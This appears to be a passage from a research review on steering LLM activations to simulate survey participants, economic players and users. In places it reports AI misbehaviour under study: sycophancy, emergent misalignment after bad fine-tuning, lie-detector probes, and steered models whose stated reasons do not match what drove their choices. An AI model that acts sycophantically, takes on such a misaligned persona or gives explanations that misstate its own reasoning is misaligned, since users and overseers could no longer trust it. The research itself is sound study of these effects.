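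Pushing a trait up and pushing it down can also have unequal effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who are wrong. In two instruction-tuned models, steering towards doubting or scrutinising personas reduced sycophancy, but steering towards agreeable personas did not produce a matching increase. The persona vectors came from general role-play and had little overlap with the sycophancy direction, but they preserved the models' accuracy when the user was right, which a vector built specifically against sycophancy did not. An experimenter who wants agreeable and disagreeable versions of one participant therefore can't assume that λ and −λ will give equal and opposite characters. Switching to prompts may not help, since Miehling and others found similar asymmetries in prompted personas.

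The model's starting point for steering can also shift during a conversation. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of ...* describes work by Lu and others on Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They measured how far each model's activations lay from its usual assistant character during conversations. The activations stayed where they were in coding conversations but moved steadily away from that character in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Adding a vector of constant strength to a drifting model may therefore produce a different persona at the twentieth turn than at the second. This could affect a simulated user that has to stay irritable through a long exchange, but not a simulated participant that answers one question.

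The effect of steering also depends on when the vector is added, and models may differ in this. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), adding a vector while Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B processed the prompt changed whether it acted by itself or asked the user for help. Adding the vector only while the model wrote its response had no detectable effect. Most of the model's layers use a recurrent mechanism that carries a running summary forward, and Yap suggests that the decision was already in that summary before the first word of the response. Other researchers have successfully steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by intervening only on the response tokens. Those experiments mostly changed how the text was written, so the difference could be due to the architecture, or to what a model does being determined earlier than how it phrases it.

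### Reading a trait and controlling it

A probe can detect a trait accurately even if the model doesn't use that information when it acts, so steering along the probe's direction may not change the model's behaviour.

Yap tested this on five traits of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a lot of the trait and the other a little. Yap converted the model's activations on these prompts into SAE features, trained a probe on the features, and used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into an ordinary steering vector. The model then worked through 50 tasks with and without steering, and could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

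Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were requests for help. The autonomy vector at strength 2 cut these requests from about 1.0 to 0.1 per task and raised all other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1. The increase was about one standard deviation across tasks (Cohen's d of 1.01), a large effect by the usual conventions.

Steering had different effects on two other traits, although Yap's probes predicted them almost equally well from the same SAE at the same layer. "Tool-use eagerness" is a readiness to use tools, and "risk calibration" covers a taste for novel approaches and a tolerance of uncertainty. The probes' R², the share of the variation in the labels that a probe accounts for, was 0.792 for tool use and 0.795 for risk. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017. At strength 3, the tool-use vector raised tool calls other than requests for help from 0.3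 to 4.0 per task. The risk vector reduced requests for help without increasing other tool calls, and in the result Yap highlights, the model used no tools in 70% of tasks.

Yap's conclusion that the risk direction is "causally inert" is too strong. At strength 2, the same vector significantly raised the share of tool calls that Yap counted as risky, by 0.40 standard deviations, and its effect on whether the model asked for help was as large as any in the study. It failed on the number of tool calls other than requests for help, which is a more natural measure of eagerness to use tools than of attitude to risk. None of the 35 steered conditions used a random direction, so any disturbance of that size might have caused the drop in activity. Yap's practical warning still holds, because R² did not predict which vectors would steer. The deference vector, with an R² of only 0.737, did better than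 the risk vector.

Studies of truth allow a stricter test, because researchers can delete a direction as well as push along it. If u is a unit vector, the usual way to delete its direction is

h' = h − (h·u)u

For the three-number token used earlier, h = (1, 2, 2) and u = (0.71, 0, 0.71). The projection h·u is 2.12, and subtracting 2.12u from h leaves (−0.5, 2, 0.5). This vector's projection on u is zero, so a probe along u now gives no signal. If the model relied on that direction, its answers should change.

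A model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun will deny it when playing Aristotle. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether the role changes only the model's words or also what it represents as true. They used truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false ones. The main comparison, explained in a companion post, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, pairs falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. Both kinds are false, so any difference in the probe's reading should reflect what the persona would accept.

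Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, added the deletion test. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the probe readings also shifted towards "true". But deleting the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, so the shifted readings don't show that a change in the models' beliefs produced the answers. For example, if the persona had raised acceptance of a set of falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in its effect would leave acceptance at about 57%.

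Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but deleting its direction removed only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of these results but less confident about the mechanism. All the probes were linear, so the models might hold the same information in another form that survives the deletion. Either way, the probe's high correlation with the answers was a poor guide to what produced them.

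A probe's results also depend on which token it reads. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), an established truth probe scored 0.63 on personas that assert falsehoods, which the paper calls close to chance. Its score rose to 0.90 when it read the token that ends the turn instead of the last token of the statement. It was still not trustworthy, because it scored only 0.16 on a check for confusion with mere compliance. A redesigned probe with different training data reached 0.98. A researcher's finding that a steered participant "believes" its answers therefore depends partly on the choice of token and training data.

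Some directions do pass the deletion test. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. In a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own persona direction cut such behaviour from about 21% of answers to about 10%. Deleting a random direction that did similar damage to coherence left it near 22%, and deleting a direction taken from a model with different bad training did not help. About half the behaviour remained, so the direction was only part of the cause, but the random control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the drop.

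### Hewitt's case against linear directions

All the methods so far assume that a direction keeps its meaning when the model is pushed further along it or when another vector is added. John Hewitt (2026) challenges that assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* with two deliberately constructed counterexamples. (He is a computer scientist at Columbia University, not the Hewitt who helped forecast the results of survey experiments.) The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. In the version Hewitt criticises, a longer push also means more of the concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

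To break the link between a vector's length and the intensity of its effect, Hewitt trained a single vector together with four strengths, each of which steers the model towards a different one of four tasks and no other. One of the tasks is to write responses with a negative tone. Doubling the strength of such a vector might therefore replace a gloomy simulated participant with one who isn't gloomy at all and does something unrelated.

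For the second counterexample, Hewitt trained v₁ to steer towards one task, v₂ towards another, and their sum towards a third task unrelated to either. Researchers who build a persona by adding a "thrifty" vector to an "anxious" one assume that the sum will steer towards both traits, and that assumption fails here.

It may seem odd that one direction can do several jobs, since the steering formula only adds. But the later layers do not respond in proportion to what they receive. Many of their components stay at zero until an input passes a threshold. Suppose the push along v has length x, and two later quantities depend on it as follows, where max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero:

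A = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2)

B = max(0, x − 2)

At x = 1.5, A is 0.5 and B is 0. At x = 3, A is 0 and B is 1. If A makes the text gloomy and B makes it formal, moderate steering produces gloomy text and strong steering produces formal text instead. This is a toy example, and Hewitt's vectors may not work this way, but a network with billions of weights can combine features in far stranger ways.

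The best reply to Hewitt's argument is that additive steering often works, as he concedes. For instance, most of Feng and others' personality vectors had a nearly linear effect. Hewitt trained his vectors to behave strangely, and finding a few such directions by deliberate search in an activation space with thousands of dimensions doesn't show that a difference in means will behave the same way.

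Hewitt responds to the objection that his trained vectors are unnatural. He sees no reason to regard an average over high-dimensional activations, or an SAE feature, as more natural than a trained vector. He argues that trained vectors also tend to steer better and damage the text less, so they have the stronger claim if performance is the test. He invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really be linear, at least in some contexts.

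His experiments show what can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens with the vectors that simulation researchers use. That frequency matters more to these researchers, and there is little direct evidence on it. Yap's tool-use vector is one suggestive case, since nobody designed it to cause misbehaviour. At strength 2 the model called no tools in 58% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. At strength 3 it made about four calls per task, and 88% of its calls were web searches. Yap describes this as a jump to a new mode of behaviour. With the autonomy vector, by contrast, the effect rose smoothly to a peak before the model stopped calling tools altogether at strength 5. The persistence and risk vectors only suppressed activity.

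For a simulation, this means testing the vector at every strength and in every combination the study will use. A result at strength 1 is weak evidence about strength 0.5 or 2, even if the vector's label is the same.

### Loss of coherence and answer quality

The most familiar failure of steering is that the model's output breaks down at high strength, and the usual checks can miss this. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). GPT-4.1-mini scored the text for the trait and for coherence. Coherence fell in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one. They attribute this to extreme personas taking the model far from its normal output, into text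 it seldom produces.

They also ran three standard tests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. Perplexity, which here measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, did not track the loss of coherence in Qwen and tracked it only roughly in Llama. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell somewhat, but only after coherence had begun to collapse.

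The likely reason for the MMLU result is that choosing a letter requires one good token, while writing a paragraph requires a hundred, each building on the last. Many simulated surveys also ask for a letter or a number, so a steered participant could complete one without visible trouble and still be unable to explain any of its answers coherently. It is unclear whether those answers would be useful, but asking for a short written reason on a sample of items would at least reveal the problem.

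The same weakness affects activation capping, a remedy from Lu and others. Instead of adding a constant vector, capping limits how far activations can move along the direction that separates the assistant from other characters, and it leaves tokens within the normal range unchanged. The Decoder reports that capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without hurting benchmark performance. But benchmark scores changed little in Izawa and colleagues' experiments even when the text broke down, so stable scores are only modest evidence that the text stayed intact. Capping also keeps a model near its assistant character, while most simulations need the model to move away from it.

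Izawa and colleagues propose a different remedy. They suspect that steering the residual stream does damage because the stream carries everything the model has computed, including much that is unrelated to the persona. So they looked for where the persona enters the stream. They compared persona vectors across layers and found that the direction changed sharply after one attention layer, then stayed nearly constant. The layer was 20 in Qwen for most personas and 14 in Llama.

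They then divided that layer's output among its attention heads. Each head adds its own vector to the layer's output, so the difference-in-means method gives a small persona vector pᵢ for head i, and the sum of these is the persona vector p for the whole layer. The score

sᵢ = pᵢ · p

is high when a head contributes a lot in the direction of the total. The same three heads ranked near the top for all six personas in Qwen, and another three did in Llama. Setting the high-scoring heads to zero in Qwen sharply reduced the persona even when the prompt asked for it, while removing random heads did not.

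Steering only these heads kept the text much more coherent. The researchers compared methods by the highest average trait score each reached with coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the usual method of steering the residual stream scored 17.8, while steering the three heads scored 60.7. The researchers tested amplifying and suppressing each of the six personas, for 12 conditions in total. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of them for Qwen and 9 for Llama. In Llama, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer was better for amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

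The coherence score penalises hallucination, so the hallucinating persona could not do well on both measures under any method. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but in several layers rather than one. The heads may therefore also be spread across layers in the 70-billion-parameter models that some simulation studies use.

A more serious concern for simulation is that these heads may control style but not decisions. Izawa and colleagues call them "style modulation heads" because they change a model's manner with little effect on how well it recalls facts or follows instructions. That is an advantage for a chatbot, but a simulated cautious investor has to make cautious choices as well as sound cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that change what a model says about its risk-taking are largely separate from those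 that change how it plays. Head-level steering could therefore produce a fluent, convincing character whose decisions have hardly changed, and the trait and coherence scores would not show it.

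## Steering simulated participants in economic and creative tasks

Economic games are a stricter test of steering than written answers, because the outcome is a choice or a sum of money and needs no judge to interpret it. Fan and colleagues made the fullest comparison of steering with prompting in such games, giving Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a lottery, an ultimatum game and two creativity tasks. In the lottery, the model chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and a gamble with a 50% chance of n tokens and otherwise nothing. The researchers raised n from 10 to 180 in steps of 5 and put each question to 40 "agents" (separate runs of the same model).

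### The switching point

As the reward n rises, more runs take the gamble. The switching point is the reward at which half of them do. The researchers estimate it by drawing a straight line between the results at the two nearest rewards they tested. For example, if 30% of runs gamble at 70 tokens and 60% at 75, the line crosses 50% at about 73 tokens.

A gamble with n = 100 pays 50 tokens on average, the same as the safe option, so a player who is indifferent to risk switches at 100. A cautious player switches later and a bold one earlier. Economists often describe such attitudes by assuming that a person values x tokens at x^a, where a is 1 for someone indifferent to risk, lower for a cautious person and higher for a bold one. At the switching point the two options have equal value:

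½·n^a = 50^a, so a = ln 2 / ln(n/50)

Switching at 125 tokens gives a = 0.76, which indicates mild caution. As the switching point falls towards 50, a grows without limit. Below 50 the equation has no positive solution, because the gamble's best outcome is worse than the guaranteed payment and no taste for risk could make it attractive.

### A prompt, two features and a probe

The table shows what Fan and colleagues found in the lottery. The last column applies the formula above to their figures.

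| Condition | Reward at which choices shift | a |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | about 125 | 0.76 |
| Prompt: "barely" inclined to take risks | about 125 | 0.76 |
| Prompt: "slightly" inclined to take risks | 20–25 | none |
| Two SAE features raised by 0.6 and 0.4 | from about 75 | 1.7 |
| The same features raised by 0.7 and 0.5 | 65–70 | 2.1–2.6 |
| Probe, various strengths | anywhere from about 30 to 200 | none below 50; 0.5 at 200 |

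Replacing "barely" with "slightly" in the description took the model from no change in behavior to an extreme change. A model that switches to the risky option at 25 tokens prefers a coin toss for 25 tokens to a certain 50, which even a large appetite for risk doesn't explain. A person would do that only by mistake or to play a part. The model may have taken the description as an instruction to pick whichever option was called risky, and the experiment labeled one "Risky Option".

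The SAE settings gave intermediate results, and the simulated participants began to gamble only at rewards above 50, where a bold player might reasonably do so. The features' meaning is less clear. One is labeled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal". The other is labeled "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution", which could describe a careful person as easily as a reckless one. The researchers raised both together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

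The probe gave the finest control. The researchers set a target switching point, tried a coarse grid of steering strengths and then narrowed the range by repeated halving until the model's switching point was close enough to the target. The mean error was about 2 tokens. This is strong evidence that behaviour changes smoothly with strength, since the search would fail if behaviour changed abruptly. However, it doesn't measure predictive accuracy, because the search stops only when the error is small. At targets below 50 tokens, the probe also produced the same unreasonable choices as the "slightly" prompt. The probe pipeline worked similarly on a much smaller model, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, though the researchers did not repeat the SAE and prompting comparisons there.

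Fan and colleagues also listed the SAE features that were most active while the unsteered model played. Most were about probabilities and choosing between options, but one was about explaining why the assistant could not fulfil an unethical request. This may only reflect how the feature was labelled, or it could mean that some of the model's apparent caution comes from training that discourages it from endorsing gambling. In that case, a switching point of 125 would partly reflect company policy. After steering, the raised feature topped the list. This shows only that the researchers had raised it, although they take it as confirmation that steering changed the mechanism.

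### Stronger prompts in the lottery

Because a one-line description is a weak prompt, Fan and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts, which give the model examples with answers before the real question, and chain-of-thought prompts, which ask it to reason before answering. They also combined the two in prompts with six reasoned examples, where the share choosing the gamble ranged from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens throughout. Asking the model to reason without examples moved it in the wrong direction, to about 140.

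They conclude that prompting offers little leverage over risk in this model, but the comparison is flawed because they ran the stronger prompts on a separate installation of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a higher temperature and free-text answers instead of multiple choice. On that installation, the switching point was near 100 without any intervention, so the change of set-up alone moved it by about 25 tokens, roughly half as much as the SAE steering did. A steering strength tuned on one installation may therefore produce a simulated participant who behaves differently on another.

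Better persona descriptions may succeed where examples failed. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the same Llama model played a foraging game in which richer locations carried a higher risk of predator attack. The researchers wrote eight personas using the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape people's intentions. The model's measured risk tolerance rose in order across all eight. Eight steps are coarser than a probe's continuous scale, but they would be enough for many experiments. They also contradict the idea that prompted risk attitudes are all or nothing.

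### Vectors built from words and from choices

Fan and colleagues trained and tested their risk probe on the same lottery, in which the safe option was always 50 tokens. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested whether risk vectors carry over to new gambles. They built three vectors of equal length for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. One was the average difference between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "guarantee".

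The other two vectors came from the model's own valuations. For one, the researchers asked how much the model would pay to play each of many gambles. For the other, they had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. The model had no memory of the previous choice. Under this procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, the kinds of gamble the model likes best win most often, so how often each kind wins indicates the model's preferences. The researchers then used regression to predict these preferences from the model's activations, and used the regression coefficients as the steering vector.

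The researchers tested all three vectors on four classic choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, and the same choice with losses. The vectors built from valuations made the model's choices riskier when added and safer when subtracted. The word vector barely changed the choices, even though it had the same length and the researchers tried it at every layer. This suggests that an arbitrary vector of that length wouldn't have been enough, although random directions would have made a better control. It also suggests that researchers who want to change decisions should build the vector from decisions rather than from words about them.

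It is not certain what the successful vectors changed. They worked best at layer 39, very close to the model's output. In Zhu and colleagues' example prompt, the gamble is option A and the certain amount is option B. If they kept this order throughout, part of the effect could be a push towards the letter A. The vectors also changed how risky the model rated activities such as bungee jumping, but they worked best for that at much earlier layers (8 and 28). Whether a "risk" vector mainly affects judgement or choice can therefore depend on the layer a researcher picks.

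### Financial choices

Steering should make a simulated investor more cautious without impairing the model's knowledge of how investments work. Hui Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-IT in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. They asked the model to choose between a fund that tracks American shares and US government bonds, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They either raised an SAE feature labelled as avoidance and caution or told the model to be more risk-averse by a set percentage, such as 10%, 20% or 30%.

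The SAE feature and the prompt both moved the model towards bonds, but the probability of choosing them changed gradually with the feature and jumped with the prompt. The jumps also appeared in GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and with increments as fine as 1%. The instruction itself may partly explain them, since it is hard to say what a person would do if told to be 3% more risk-averse.

The most useful experiment offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so being risk-averse was no reason to choose the smaller one. The model chose the larger project at every SAE steering strength tested, but when it was prompted to be risk-averse, it switched to the smaller one as the instruction grew stronger. Prompts about risk also led the model to answer a factual question about bond prices and interest rates incorrectly, while SAE steering left its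 answer correct. The smaller project's name, "Project Beta", may have added to the confusion in the project task, because beta is also the finance term for how strongly an investment moves with the market.

Chen and colleagues attribute these mistakes to "concept leakage", in which the prompt activates ideas besides the intended one. They sorted thousands of SAE features into 46 economic topics and compared activity with and without the instruction. Activity rose most for risk aversion, but the largest unintended change was about half as big. This measurement favours SAE steering by design. Raising one feature leaves the others at that layer unchanged, and the comparison leaves out any effects on later layers. A prompt contains extra words, and the model will represent those words even if they don't affect its decision. The choice between the two projects is therefore better evidence than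 the feature counts.

A similar test is easy to add to any study. Every steered participant should answer a few questions in which one option is better whatever the person's tastes, and a steering strength that produces wrong answers is too high. The lottery in Fan and colleagues' study already includes such questions, since every reward below 50 tokens creates one, and participants steered with the "slightly" prompt or the strongest probe settings answer them incorrectly.

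Chen and colleagues also steered optimism in a task where Gemma classified more than two million short news reports about companies as good or bad for the share price. Without steering, it classified 67.6% as good. Adjusting a positive-sentiment feature moved this share smoothly between 58.4% and 77.4%. Instructions to be less optimistic or more negative cut it to between 0.0% and 0.2%, which removed most of the information from the answers. The only answers allowed were "positive" and "negative", so the model may have interpreted "more negative" as a request to answer "negative".

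Steering downwards slightly improved a simulated trading strategy based on the classifications. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility, rose from 4.24 to 4.51, which shows that the steered model could still tell good news from bad. In another experiment, the model wrongly predicted that interest rates on short-term government debt would rise during the 2008 crisis, and raising a feature related to central-bank policy corrected the forecast. Because the researchers chose the feature after seeing the error, this result is weak evidence of whether steering would improve forecasts whose outcome is not yet known.

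### Accepting an offer and being generous

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Fan and colleagues had Llama play the responder and measured its acceptance threshold, the offer it accepted half the time. Without intervention, Llama began to accept at about 30 tokens. A prompt describing a selfless character lowered this to 10, and steering with the probe could set the threshold anywhere from 30 to 60.

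Stronger prompts worked well in this game. With six reasoned examples in the prompt, the threshold fell step by step as more of them accepted the offer, from about 40 tokens when all six rejected it to about 10 when all six accepted. The researchers acknowledge that steering's advantage over prompting depends on the trait and is much smaller here than in the lottery.

A more basic problem is that they call acceptance altruism. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive offer, because something is better than nothing. People often reject low offers, and Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, describe the game as a case where human behaviour departs notably from theoretical rationality. A standard model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt separates the motives. If a player receives x and the other receives y, the player's satisfaction is

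U = x − e·max(y − x, 0) − g·max(x − y, 0)

where e is the dislike of having less than the other player (envy, roughly) and g is the dislike of having more (guilt). For an offer n of up to 50, the responder accepts if n − e(100 − 2n) is at least zero, which means

n ≥ 100e / (1 + 2e)

A threshold of 40 tokens corresponds to e = 2, one of 30 to e = 0.75 and one of 10 to e = 0.125. Generosity towards someone poorer depends on g, which doesn't appear in the condition. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the model less envious or more interested in the money, but the experiment cannot show whether it also makes the model kinder. Thresholds above 50 are odder, because the model then rejects offers that would give it more than the proposer.

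One of the researchers' own checks adds to the doubt. The probe scores acceptance higher than rejection, so its average score should fall as steering makes the model harder to please. The researchers report that the score rose instead, and they don't explain why.

The dictator game is a better test of generosity because the recipient cannot reject the offer, so the giver has no selfish reason to share. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used it with Qwen2.5-7B. They built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, using a close variant of the persona-vector method, and added it at layer 20 of 28.

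With $100 to divide, the unsteered model gave away $15 on average. At a steering strength of 3, it gave as much as $55. People typically give less than a third, so weaker steering could probably match them better. Positive steering also raised the model's offers in an ultimatum game and in an "apology" game, in which the model had previously cost the other player $100.

Negative steering was less successful. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that the model gave more again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness isn't simply the opposite of altruism in the model's activations. Another possible explanation is that strong steering in any direction disrupts the decision and moves the answer towards the middle of the scale. If so, some of the increase in giving under positive steering would have the same cause. They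 report no comparison with random directions, which could distinguish between these explanations. Coherence also fell at high strengths in either direction, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, had more success steering models towards selfishness. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, they found that most of the models they tested preferred equal splits in dictator-style games, and that the models' dislike of inequality, estimated with the Fehr and Schmidt model, exceeded levels typical in human experiments. Control vectors, another name for steering vectors, reliably moved the models towards maximising their own payoff. Rewording the task to hide its social context also did so, while persona prompts had a smaller effect. In an earlier version of the work, steering was less consistent in a job-search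 task, where the player repeatedly decides whether to take an offer or wait for a better one. Most simulations that interest economists are more like this task than a single split of $100.

Other work on the dictator game steers an attribute from the player's description instead of a motive. For example, *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) extracts the vector that separates "male" from "female" players.

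### When reasons and choices come apart

A steered participant usually explains its choice, and the explanation changes with the steering vector. In the dictator game, Sun and Zhang found that the word "utility" appeared an average of 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3 and 0.02 times at +3, while "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1 times. The answers at the two strengths read as if they came from quite different people.

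The model's choices did not always change in line with its wording. In the apology game, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings given by an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, but increased the payment by only half. The gap was wider for a second vector, built in the same way for forgiveness. The researchers tested it in eight games, such as one where the model decides how much money to entrust to someone who kept everything last time. Stronger steering made the answers sound more forgiving in every game, but in several the model's decisions became *less* forgiving.

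In the trust games, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence slowly and sent small sums of around $30. The unsteered model expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties, or discussed the possible profit, and sent more. A forgiving person might be careful with money after a betrayal, so the amount sent may be a poor measure of forgiveness. But that doesn't explain the results of another game, in which the model could pay $5 to make a player who had taken too much lose $15. Its decisions in that game also became less forgiving as the steering strength rose. If the study had relied only on a judge's ratings, it would have reported a successful forgiveness vector.

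Asking a model which considerations mattered may not reliably show which ones influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-IT score the importance of economic topics when making forecasts, then compared these scores with estimates of how much each topic's features had contributed. The two agreed fairly well for some forecasts, but for four others, including the interest rate on short-term government debt, the correlation was not statistically significant. The estimates are approximate, but researchers should still treat a simulated participant's stated reasons as another outcome to measure, not as an account of how it decided.

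Choices in games also depend on what a player expects of others. Someone may send money in a trust game out of kindness or because they expect a good return. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for expecting altruism and forgiveness from other people. These vectors shifted the model's predictions about the other player more, and more often in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. If the result holds in other models, an experimenter could vary a participant's beliefs about others while holding its motives roughly constant, although the two kinds of vector overlap. This is hard to do with human participants, which makes it one of the more attractive uses of steering for economists.

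### Creativity

Steering did worse on creativity, which is a capability rather than a preference. Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for detailed uses of a brick and for improvements to a stapler. Five language models from different families scored the answers for the number, variety, originality and detail of the ideas, with the method behind each answer hidden.

Raising three SAE features linked to creative expression, unconventional thinking and innovation lowered the average brick score by 0.23 points and raised the stapler score by 0.45. A prompt describing a creative person raised them by 0.04 and 0.34. Asking the model to reason first raised the brick score much more, by 1.52 points, and combining this request with six highly original human answers raised it by 1.48. On the stapler, a creative persona with a request to reason raised the score by 0.59, slightly more than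 steering. The researchers could not try examples for the stapler because no suitable collection of human answers existed.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The same creative persona added 0.04 points on one installation of the model and 0.49 on the other, a gap as large as the whole SAE effect on the stapler. The judges also agreed less about the stapler answers to the stronger prompts (an average correlation of 0.42) than about the brick ones (0.68). Longer answers tended to score higher, even though the judges were instructed to ignore length. Length accounted for 43% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and about 13% in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. If the request to reason also led to longer ideas, that would explain part of its large advantage, but probably not all of it.

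Probes appear to work far better than SAE features. As the target creativity score on the brick task rose from 3 to 9, the steered model's average score rose from about 4.0 to 8.2. A probe trained only on brick answers had much the same effect for staplers, paperclips and bowls. But GPT-5 labelled the probe's training data, and GPT-5 alone scored these results. Fan and colleagues note that the judge is at least not the model being steered. A probe trained this way still learns whatever GPT-5 scores highly, which may include length and a particular style, and steering towards those traits would then raise the scores. Transfer to other objects doesn't rule this out, because a bias towards long answers would raise scores for those objects too.

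The researchers used five judges for the other methods because, they argue, a single judge's scores would mix real creativity with that judge's preferences. But only one judge scored the probe's answers. Scoring them with the other four would be an easy improvement, and human ratings would be better still. Until then, the probe's range of about four points isn't comparable with the 1.52 points from reasoning prompts, particularly since part of that range comes from making the answers worse than usual.

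### Forty runs are not forty people

The 40 agents in these experiments differ only in their labels and in the random choices made while generating text, not in their histories, incomes or temperaments. With 400 agents, researchers could estimate one steered model's behavior more precisely, but the simulated people would be no more varied.

A steered model can have the right average switching point and still misrepresent the population because its runs vary too little. Suppose that people's switching points are spread evenly from 50 to 200 tokens, so that half of them gamble at 125. A researcher steers a model until it also switches at 125, and all 40 runs switch within a few tokens of one another. At a reward of 80 tokens, 20% of the people would gamble but none of the runs would. The simulation would be wrong at most rewards other than 125. Prompting has the same weakness. *Noise, Adaptation,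 and Strategy* (2025) found that the minimum prices simulated sellers set in auctions clustered tightly under each risk instruction and varied less than those of human subjects.

Steering could help here, because a researcher can give each run its own steering strength. Forty strengths that produce switching points from 50 to 200 would reproduce the spread in the example, which would be hard to do with adverbs. Fan and colleagues didn't try this, and they collected no human data for their tasks, so they showed that they could put a switching point where they wanted it, but not that any setting resembles a group of people.

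*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict those people's lottery choices. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants made. If an open model had the same bias, a researcher could correct it by steering the model towards the human average.

Matching the average human answer would still prove little, because the researcher would have used the human answers to choose the steering strengths. The researcher needs to test whether the same strengths predict what the same people do in a task not used for tuning, such as a lottery with losses or a choice of pension fund.

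## Steering simulated users of AI systems

In an economic game, researchers measure the simulated participant's choices, but in a test of an AI system they measure the system's performance, and the simulated user's behaviour affects the result. A developer who tests a customer-service bot only on patient, well-organised customers will overestimate it. Language models tend to play that kind of customer because they stay as agreeable as a trained assistant even when they play the person being helped. Researchers call this tendency assistant bias.

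### Assistant bias in tests of AI agents

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles 165 airline and retail requests. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, the people and the models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

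When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with about 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They complained less than people did and tried another approach more often. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

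A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Four models trained to imitate users or characters produced rates below the human one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions. Better prompting isn't a simple fix. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a persona prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants were also role-playing, and someone whose own flight has been cancelled may be angrier than a paid volunteer, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the study found.

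Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and compared its success with simulated and human customers on 18 retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded in 39% with American participants. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded in 31% with people. Part of this gap may be chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about one time in six. The average gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points).

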